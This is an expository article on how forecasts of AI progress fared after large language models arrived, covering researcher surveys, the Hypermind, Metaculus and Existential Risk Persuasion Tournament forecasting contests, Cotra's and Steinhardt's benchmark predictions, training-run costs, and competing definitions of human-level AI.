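# How Language Models Changed Forecasts of AI Progress, and Whether Human-Level Comparisons Still Work

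## What forecasters predicted and what "human-level" can mean

Researchers have forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when, since the field began in the 1950s. Most of these forecasts compare machines with people, predicting for example when a machine will play chess as well as a grandmaster, pass a school exam, or do any job a person can do. Between 2020 and 2023, large language models reached several such milestones years before most forecasters expected, and many forecasters then predicted earlier dates for the milestones that remained.

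A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It uses an artificial neural network, which combines many simple calculations controlled by billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network receives text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Bowman (2023) compares this to autocomplete in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. After training on enough text, the network can also translate, answer questions and write computer code. Developers usually train the model further on human examples and ratings, because otherwise it tends to continue an instruction instead of following it.

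OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Its design is nearly the same as that of the original 2018 GPT, which could label short texts but not write coherent ones. The main difference was scale, and according to Bowman, training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation. In November 2022 OpenAI brought LLMs to the general public by releasing ChatGPT, a later model of the same family with a chat window that anyone could use. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and outperformed qualified people on many graduate and professional exams.

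A language model's error in predicting text is easy to forecast from its scale. A "scaling law" is a fitted curve that relates this error to the model's size, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. OpenAI fitted such a curve to small models that together had used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 would need, and accurately predicted GPT-4's overall error from it. But the curve doesn't show which skills a model with a given error will have. A model may consistently fail at a task that another, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. Researchers didn't discover that GPT-3 could reason step by step on request until several months after its wide release. Forecasters therefore had to rely on judgement to predict when a machine would write essays or prove theorems.

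### The forms of a forecast, and how to score one

The most familiar forecast is a date for a milestone, the first time an AI system performs some described task. A date alone hides the forecaster's uncertainty, so survey designers also ask for probabilities. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

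Forecasts depended on how the survey worded the question, although both wordings should draw out the same beliefs. For "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% point was 17 years ahead among people who supplied years and 34 among people who supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives the more accurate answer, and they weight the two equally. Milestone dates are also hard to check afterwards, because the survey counts a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year if it chose to.

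Forecasting benchmark scores avoids much of this trouble. The forecaster predicts the best score by a given date on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The research group Epoch AI checked a set of such forecasts for 2025. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

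A forecast can also give the probability that an event will happen before a deadline. Whether such a forecast proves right depends heavily on how the event is worded. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Some months later, when AI systems were proving dozens of obscure theorems, Cotra concluded that the prediction had failed, but then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

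To see how forecasts are scored, suppose a forecaster predicts in January what the best AI system will score on a certain test in December. The median is 50%, so the forecaster thinks a higher and a lower score equally likely. The 90% interval runs from 35% to 65%, which leaves a 5% chance of a lower score and a 5% chance of a higher one. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, a December score of 53% lands at the 63rd percentile of the forecast, meaning that the forecaster put 63% of the probability at or below that score. That result is unremarkable. A score of 68% lands at about the 98th percentile, far out in the tail. The percentile matters more than the size of the miss, which is 18 points. A less certain forecaster with the same median and an interval from 20% to 80% would also have missed by 18 points, but the score would have landed at an unremarkable 84th percentile.

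A yes-or-no event has no percentile, so forecasts of one are commonly judged by the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

An outcome at the 98th percentile of a forecast does not by itself show that the forecaster was bad. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one outcome in twenty land above the 95th percentile. A forecaster whose predictions run so low that 40% of outcomes land there is eight times as likely to see a single outcome do so, and more than 300 times as likely to see three out of four. Someone who began by thinking good calibration ten times likelier than this bias would still lean slightly towards good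 calibration after one such outcome, but after three in four would think the bias more than 30 times likelier.

But the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. One new model can raise the best scores in mathematics, law and programming in the same week, and three surprises with the same cause provide little more evidence than one. How the examples were chosen also matters, because people repeat forecasts that missed more often than those that were about right.

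### Surprise, revision and obsolescence

Here, a surprise is an outcome that forecasters had considered unlikely, and a revision is a change to a forecast. Either can happen without the other. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. This was a large revision, but no outcome had shown either date to be wrong, and 2060 may still prove the better guess. Conversely, a forecaster who badly mispredicts a test score may keep the same date for general intelligence, believing that the test measured less than people had supposed.

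A measure of AI progress can become obsolete even if every forecast was accurate. This can happen when it no longer distinguishes between systems. A test is saturated when the leading systems all score so near the ceiling that the differences between their scores are meaningless. Something similar happened to a measure that states AI ability in hours of human work. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks.

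A good exam result is informative about a person partly because people who pass the exam can usually do many other things too. The inference from passing to wider ability may fail for a machine. Human scores also don't carry over from one test to the next. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that when a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, the old human baseline is no longer of much use.

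### Who the human is

What counts as human level on a test depends on which humans are used for comparison, as two benchmarks from early forecasting contests show. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects, and MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, "expert level" on MMLU is 89.8%, which corresponds to the 95th percentile of human test takers within each subject. No one person is that good at law, medicine and physics at once, so the figure describes a group of specialists, not an individual. On MATH, the humans were computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%. A model that scored 60% would beat the weakest of these students but fall well below the strongest. Most adults with a degree would solve fewer than half of the problems.

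Milestone forecasts ask when a machine will do a particular task as well as a person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first of the AI Impacts surveys, gave its standard as expert or professional performance, but the individual tasks vary more than this suggests. The list that Grace and colleagues used in 2023 includes beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of play, writing a song that listeners cannot tell from a hit artist's new one, and solving a mathematical problem that no one has yet solved. The Atari task compares the machine with a beginner and the last task compares it with the whole mathematical profession, so there is little reason to expect both to require the same level of machine ability.

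Some forecasters compare computers with the brain's computing power rather than with human behaviour. They estimate how much computation a brain performs and ask when computers will offer as much at an affordable price. It hardly matters whose brain they use, because a professor's and a novice's are much the same hardware. The target differs greatly, though, depending on whether they count the operations a brain performs in a second or over all the years in which a child learns. Equal computation would not mean equal learning, either. Bowman estimates that an LLM is trained on more than 10,000 times as much text as a person takes in while growing up. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, argue that a system need not resemble the brain and should be judged by what it can do.

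More recently, researchers began using human working time to measure AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimated the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human hours, and the AI system itself usually finishes much sooner. METR pays professionals to set the times. They have about five years of experience on average and start each task with little background, as a new hire would. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers would be faster. If people twice as fast had set the times, every task would count as half as long, and the same AI systems would have horizons half as long.

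The widest human-level standard is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ most over whose abilities count. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a single well-educated adult and exclude the combined knowledge of all such adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They distinguish a system that beats the sample's median in each of ten mental faculties from one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. Morris and colleagues also use percentiles, with successive levels at 50, 90 and 99, but they count only adults who have the skill in question. For programming, which the median adult cannot do, this raises the 50th-percentile standard to the level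 of a working programmer.

The surveys of AI researchers set a higher bar. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the comparison for each task is with people who do it for a living. A questionnaire by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom from the early 2010s, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints, used the same name for an easier standard, a machine that can carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Two forecasters who give dates twenty years apart may therefore agree about the technology and differ only about which people they compare it with.

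Definitions of human-level AI also differ on cost. AI Impacts (2014), the research project behind the later surveys, separated AI that can replace a person at any price from AI that can do so at a person's wage. The first matters for how people would react to such a machine, and the second for what would happen to jobs. AI Impacts also saw a problem with the term itself. Machine skills improve at different rates, so a system that has only just matched people at its weakest skill will already be far ahead of them at many others. If so, there may never be a machine that is simply human-level, and much of what people expect from one could happen before any system meets the definition.

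Two questions remain, and they need different evidence. The first is how wrong the forecasts were and how much forecasters changed them afterwards. The second is whether we can still learn anything by comparing AI systems with humans, when their pattern of strengths and weaknesses is so different from a person's.

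## Cotra's 2023 argument that experts were surprised

*Language models surprised us*, a short essay that Ajeya Cotra published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in August 2023, examines how far off forecasters were. Cotra drafted it with the journalist Kelsey Piper while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. In 2020, Cotra had built a model that forecast AI from the brain's computing power. For nine months the press had called ChatGPT "breathtaking" and "dazzling", as though nobody had seen it coming. Cotra concluded that most specialists had not. Progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised machine learning researchers and even superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

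The essay begins with a 2021 contest in which superforecasters greatly underestimated the best scores on MATH and MMLU for June 2022. Its evidence about researchers' expectations on benchmarks is more limited and comes from Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning professor who ran the contest. He had expected slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and thought most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. Cotra found no other researcher who had written down a prediction in advance.

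The AI Impacts surveys cover far more researchers. Cotra considers the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated, though they predicted progress that was too slow in language and too fast in games and robotics. The 2022 answers were less accurate. Respondents predicted that milestones such as writing a high-school history essay were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. These experts were still too cautious even though the benchmark results of early summer 2022, a clear warning, were already public.

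Cotra's last piece of evidence is what researchers themselves said. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recalled expecting "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind", and said that the acceleration had caught many people off guard. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and many others were surprised by the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT. Academics had told Cotra much the same in private. Many of them singled out GPT-4's programming and reasoning, which surprised them even after they had used the free version of ChatGPT.

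None of this shows that the next error will be in the same direction. Steinhardt's later forecasts, for July 2023, were fairly accurate, and Cotra acknowledges that researchers were getting better at predicting benchmarks. Cotra's argument for another surprise is based mainly on spending on training. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, both superforecasters and experts had expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million. Cotra thought that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025, and that models trained at that scale would bring another leap like that of the previous 18 months. Cotra therefore asks researchers to record their forecasts for 2024 and 2025, and to predict what models will do in the real world as well as on benchmarks. Wei Dai, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how anyone could do this, since people have no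 explicit understanding of many cognitive abilities and so have little more than intuition about how hard each one will be for a machine.

### What the essay does not claim

Cotra argues that experts underestimated progress. She compares AI with people throughout the essay and doesn't argue that such comparisons have become pointless. She cites human scores as evidence that MMLU and MATH were hard, and she shows how good GPT-4 was by placing it just below expert level.

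A few months earlier, in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Cotra had warned that exam results could make people overestimate AI. Filling in a web form takes perhaps twenty small steps, and a person gets each one right about 99.99% of the time. A model that could beat most students on an exam might get each step right 80 or 90% of the time. At 90%, it would complete all twenty steps only about 12% of the time. Journalists were also asking Cotra whether an AI with an IQ of 95 meant the world would end in a couple of years. Cotra answered that the model had seen many more IQ tests than any person has, and that people's scores also rise with practice.

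The argument that human-level comparisons are obsolete starts from how quickly models closed gaps that had looked wide. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in September 2020, they described existing models as "well below human level performance" in understanding language, although models had already beaten people on several older benchmarks. Thirty months later, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, about three points below the estimated expert level. A large gap to the human score was evidently a poor guide to how long models would take to reach it. This is a problem for forecasting, but it does not settle what a human-level score means once a model has reached it.

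Other sources come closer to the stronger conclusion. Bowman argued in April 2023 that human performance is not an upper bound on what a language model can do, so forecasters have no reason to expect progress to slow at that point. According to a summary by the United Nations University, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reports that models reach near-maximum scores within months on tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Human scores could still be informative even if both observations are true. Romero and colleagues' point about outdated human baselines comes closest to the stronger conclusion.

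### Objections to the evidence

One objection, which appears in the essay's footnotes, is that the size of the recorded miss on MATH depended heavily on timing. The whole jump came from a single paper, on a model called Minerva, which appeared one day before the contest's deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If the paper had come out two days later, the superforecasters' median of 13% would have looked too optimistic. But the same forecasters still underestimated progress, because they expected models to reach only 52% by 2025. Minerva scored 50% in 2022, and would have beaten that forecast even if it had appeared two years later.

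Matthew Barnett, who also works on AI forecasting, replied that the essay had exaggerated how hard MATH was. Barnett downloaded the problems and judged that many, perhaps most, needed only the routine application of a known method. The students who supplied the human scores had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand, so lack of time may explain some of their errors. If Barnett is right, a score of 50% was less impressive than Cotra made it sound, and forecasters may have misjudged the difficulty of the test as much as the ability of the models. Their forecasts were still wrong, even though they could have read the problems.

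The statements from Hofstadter and Bengio are weaker evidence. People who had expected something like ChatGPT had less reason to talk about it, and journalists had less reason to quote them. Hofstadter was also recalling an old expectation from memory, without a date or probability that anyone could score. Cotra calls these statements "anecdata", which seems right, since they show that some eminent people were astonished but not how many others weren't.

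How surprised the experts look also depends on the survey. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls the accuracy of the 2016 panel "mind-boggling", because those 352 experts had said that AI would probably be writing high-school history essays by 2023. The 2022 survey spoiled this impression.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

A month before Cotra's essay, a colleague at Open Philanthropy published an analysis that seems to contradict it. In 2019 the foundation had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. Accurate forecasters could win cash prizes. The questions were about outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the forecasts had no overall bias towards slow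 or fast progress.

To test for bias, Prieto took Metaculus's forecast at the time each question closed and recorded the percentile where the outcome fell, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. A standard statistical test showed no significant departure from an even spread.

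But opposite errors can cancel out to produce an even spread, and Prieto found this pattern after splitting the questions into four categories. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power (for example, the total capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers) and the number of research papers in various subfields. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, but that error could easily be due to chance. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, though the evidence was weaker for the economic questions.

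The part of the tournament that resembles Cotra's evidence therefore agrees with it, since benchmarks, like contest scores and survey milestones, concern what AI systems can do. The overestimates concern other things, some only loosely connected with AI. Prieto points out that the top supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences fall. In the discussion below *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto attributed the largest computing misses to a spike in chip prices, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Still, the result limits the essay's conclusion to forecasters underestimating progress on test scores, since the tournament gives no sign that they underestimated AI's growth in general.

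The Minerva objection doesn't apply to this tournament. Prieto looked at the biggest misses and found none where a paper had transformed the record just before the deadline. Forecasters were also quite overconfident. When a forecast was too high, the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. With calibrated forecasts, four times as many outcomes would fall in the second range as in the first.

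Accuracy was poor overall. Metaculus scored these forecasts on a logarithmic scale, on which a forecaster who treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely would score zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 across all the site's questions of this type. If the logarithm is to base 2, the forecasts typically gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability as blind guessing would, compared with 4.5 times for that broader group. Scores were no better on questions with more forecasters or a shorter wait for the answer.

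A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for the site. The employee also defended the forecasts' record of beating blind guessing only about 70% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats blind guessing only two times in three, because the dice sometimes land on an improbable total.

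When asked whether the benchmark bias might be a statistical accident, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but thought forecasters had probably begun to correct for it. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon afterwards. The forecasters were Metaculus users, who don't need expertise in AI, so the tournament is only indirect evidence about experts.

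### The billion-dollar training run

Cotra predicted in the essay that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The competing estimates came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts debated and revised their predictions until the end of October 2022. Fewer than twenty experts answered the question about cost.

These forecasters expected spending to grow very slowly. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' predictions implied growth of 6 to 11% a year and the experts' 6 to 20%, whereas Epoch AI's extrapolation of past spending gave 34 to 91%. The superforecasters' median for the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 cost, but it had probably spent about $50 million by August 2022, so the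 forecast was probably already too low when they made it.

Lukas Finnveden, replying to Cotra, looked up the forecasters' reasons in the tournament's report. Some teams argued that training costs had been steady at around $10 million for several years, while others argued that a shortage of text would keep models small or that companies were cutting costs. Finnveden also noticed that the experts' initial forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters', and that the experts lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, suspected groupthink among the superforecasters. The forecasters would have done better by simply extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the tournament's first 38 resolved questions and found that individual forecasters had failed to beat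 an algorithm that did this.

Cotra's forecast was too high. The most expensive training run of 2025 with a good public estimate was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI puts its cost at $490 million. Epoch AI got this figure both from the price of renting the chips and from the cost of buying and powering them. The two calculations aren't independent, since both start from the same 246 million chip-hours, a number inferred from xAI's rather vague public statements. Even so, the actual cost would have to be about twice the estimate for the forecast to be right.

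Cotra's forecast should be judged on the largest single training run, because that is what she wrote about, but it would easily hold under a wider definition of training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

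Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the same mistake. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports his statement that some developer would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Epoch AI was more cautious, projecting in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A chart of Epoch's data in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that, as of July 2026, the most expensive run had still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

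The data cover only some models, and a billion-dollar run may already have happened. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, guesses that one 2026 model took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 2.6 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, training it would have cost about $1.3 billion, and somewhat less on newer chips. Anthropic could afford that, since by Epoch AI's estimate in *The finances of AI* it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

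The tournament forecasters did much worse than Cotra. Grok 4 cost roughly three to five times what they had expected for 2030, and it came out five years before then. Cotra was off by a factor of two but got the direction right.

The leap that Cotra expected from all this spending did come, but largely from "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, rather than from ever larger models. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025, and GPT-5 broke the pattern of each model being about a hundred times the size of the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on an index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind.

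Whether experts were then "surprised yet again", as Cotra predicted, depends on when they made their forecasts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters of 2022 had given this a 2.3% probability, and the AI experts 8.6%. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, who had seen far more AI progress by the time they made them. They were a self-selected group, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, and they got most of the benchmark scores about right. Their main error was on company earnings. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. In the Metaculus tournament, by contrast, forecasters underestimated benchmark results, and their economic forecasts were, if anything, too high.

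## Two forecasting contests on mathematics and exam questions

The contest that opens Cotra's essay began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. His research group at Berkeley had helped create two of them, MATH and MMLU. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a program can recognize what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether an image classifier can correctly label small photographs that have been altered slightly to mislead it. The contest also included two questions about computing power.

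The 60 to 70 forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. They gave a probability distribution for each benchmark and date rather than a single best guess. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, with more for the later years, so the average participant earned about $20 for forecasting one benchmark in one year.

When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found the last figure hard to believe. When his group released MATH, at least one person had told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus also gave some reason for caution, because it found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred, according to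 Prieto's review of the later Metaculus tournament (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, two or more results would have fallen outside their intervals only about 5% of the time. The other two results were towards the edges of their distributions but not very improbable.

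Only the robustness score fell short of its forecast, by less than four points. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems' capabilities were improving faster than their safety, but a small miss on one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

The MATH result depended on the timing of Minerva's release, as critics of Cotra's essay noted, but the MMLU result did not. Chinchilla set the MMLU record, and DeepMind had published it on 29 March 2022, three months before the deadline. It was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's previous record-holder, Gopher, but was better trained and scored 7.5 points higher. Forecasters missed by about 38 points on MATH and about 10 on MMLU, but the MMLU distribution was so narrow that both results fell far in the tail.

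### Were the forecasters at fault?

Part of the narrowness came from Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. The limit varied from question to question for no obvious reason. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and published his predictions, had complained about it at the time. After the results came in, he estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he could have chosen his distribution more freely. On MATH, he hadn't used the full width the site allowed, and he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. So the interface may explain some of the miss on MMLU but very little of the miss on MATH.

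Another participant thought the site encouraged low forecasts by displaying the current record, because people who knew little about AI would tend to stay close to it. The small prizes may also have discouraged effort. Steinhardt later said these particular forecasters seemed not to be very good at AI questions, or weren't trying hard enough.

But he had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Its members could draw any distribution they liked, and they still gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score by 2026 would be higher than the 50.3% Minerva reached in 2022. This is the best evidence that the contest's format was not mainly to blame.

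The forecasters could have allowed more for how little anyone knew, though this is much easier to see in hindsight. By 2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and had not yet tried having a model write out its reasoning and then comparing several attempts. On Lambada, an older language benchmark, the best score had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. A forecaster who knew of such cases could have kept a median of 13% for MATH and still given a very large jump a probability of more than a few per cent.

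### Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt had urged other machine learning researchers to put their predictions on record, and in July 2022 he published his own in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He based the forecasts on a one-hour meeting of his research group. He explained the reasoning in detail, so readers can check whether the forecasts were right for the right reasons.

For MATH, the group first asked why Minerva had done so well. Google had further trained PaLM, an existing language model, on technical writing, keeping the mathematical notation that was often filtered out of earlier collections of web text. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before it answered. It attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer, a step that alone added almost 17 points. This works because correct attempts agree, while wrong attempts are scattered across many different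 answers.

Most of these methods had room for improvement. When a smaller version of Minerva made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt reached the right answer with correct reasoning on at least 68% of problems. Choosing the most common answer scored about 25 points lower, so a better way of choosing could add up to about 25 points. Steinhardt also expected smaller gains from further training and better step-by-step reasoning. He estimated that a large laboratory that tried to improve on Minerva would most likely raise the score by about 21 points, to 71%, within a year.

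Steinhardt also extrapolated from past progress. Scores on MATH had risen by almost three points a month since March 2021, and a straight line would have reached 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so he assumed that it would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which again gave 71%.

He also had to allow for a year with little progress. By his count, laboratories had published six language models with record-setting general performance since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), about 18%. Progress could also come from work aimed specifically at mathematics, so he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.

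Steinhardt combined these considerations into a median forecast of 71%. He then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus community's forecast was 74% and he had underestimated progress before. His 10th and 90th percentiles were 55% and 90%.

For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that the two best models had different strengths. On the 19 of its 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A single model that matched Minerva in those subjects and Chinchilla in the rest would score 6.7 points higher than Chinchilla overall (20.1 × 19/57), reaching 74.2% without any new idea. Allowing for further progress, Steinhardt forecast a median of 82%. Hypermind's median was then only 72.5%, below what existing methods could apparently already achieve, and he said at the time that it seemed too low.

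### How well the reasoning held up

By the end of June 2023, the record on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the record on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU.

The MATH record came from an OpenAI paper whose researchers had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt later estimated what had caused its gain over Minerva, which he put at 18 points. He credited about 5 points to GPT-4's greater size, 4 to a better balance between size and data, and 2 to more training data. He credited another 8 to training on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer, which the researchers had meant only to make the layout of the solutions consistent. He subtracted a point because they had used much less mathematical text than Google had for Minerva. These numbers are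 guesses, since OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4.

In 2022 he had listed most of these causes and estimated their effects roughly correctly. He forgot that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and he didn't consider that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respect. GPT-4, for example, had less specialized training.

The improvement he had thought most promising, a better way of choosing among attempts, appeared in the same OpenAI paper and added about 10 points. Those points didn't count because the researchers had used training data that the rules excluded. With them, the result would have been close to 80%, around the 70th percentile of his forecast, which would still have been a good one. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% when allowed to write and run code. Forecasters disagreed about whether such a score should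 count, since the human scores came from people working without calculators.

GPT-4 set the record on MMLU with only five worked examples in its prompt. Steinhardt had correctly expected most of the gain to come from generally better models rather than from anything designed for the test, though he had probably underestimated the effect of scale. He acknowledged that two forecasts are a small sample. He was also the judge for any ambiguous result on MATH, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy".

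### Who forecast best

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus community first and himself a close second, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's but still included the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside their distribution for the second year in a row, although they had an extra month and could have read Steinhardt's published reasoning.

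The middle of this ranking is less certain. The tournament asked about scores in 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt couldn't check its forecasts directly. Instead, he compared them with Metaculus's August 2023 predictions for 2024, which drew on nearly another year of evidence. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. All four figures would have been 5% if Metaculus had agreed with the two groups. This suggests that both groups were overconfident, the superforecasters more so, but Metaculus was one of the forecasters being ranked, and its predictions could also have been wrong.

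A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. He now suspected that effort explained much of the difference. In 2022 he had been thinking of remarks experts made in hallway conversations, while the tournament asked for numbers and offered money for accuracy. Experts who volunteer a forecast may also be more likely to be right than those who don't.

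*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, simplifies the results of Steinhardt's 2021–2023 experiment. It reports that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. That fairly describes the hired forecasters in June 2022, but the only evidence about experts that year was Steinhardt's impression and a few anecdotes, and his own forecasts the following year were well calibrated.

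The longer-range forecasts from 2021 were much less accurate. Hypermind's forecasters predicted a best score of 52% on the MATH dataset by June 2025. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8%, the best result before 2025.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament began in June 2022. It was mainly about threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and the benchmark questions were a small part of it. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions helps show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

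Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy, payable after the 2024 and 2030 questions resolved, and bonuses for persuasive arguments.

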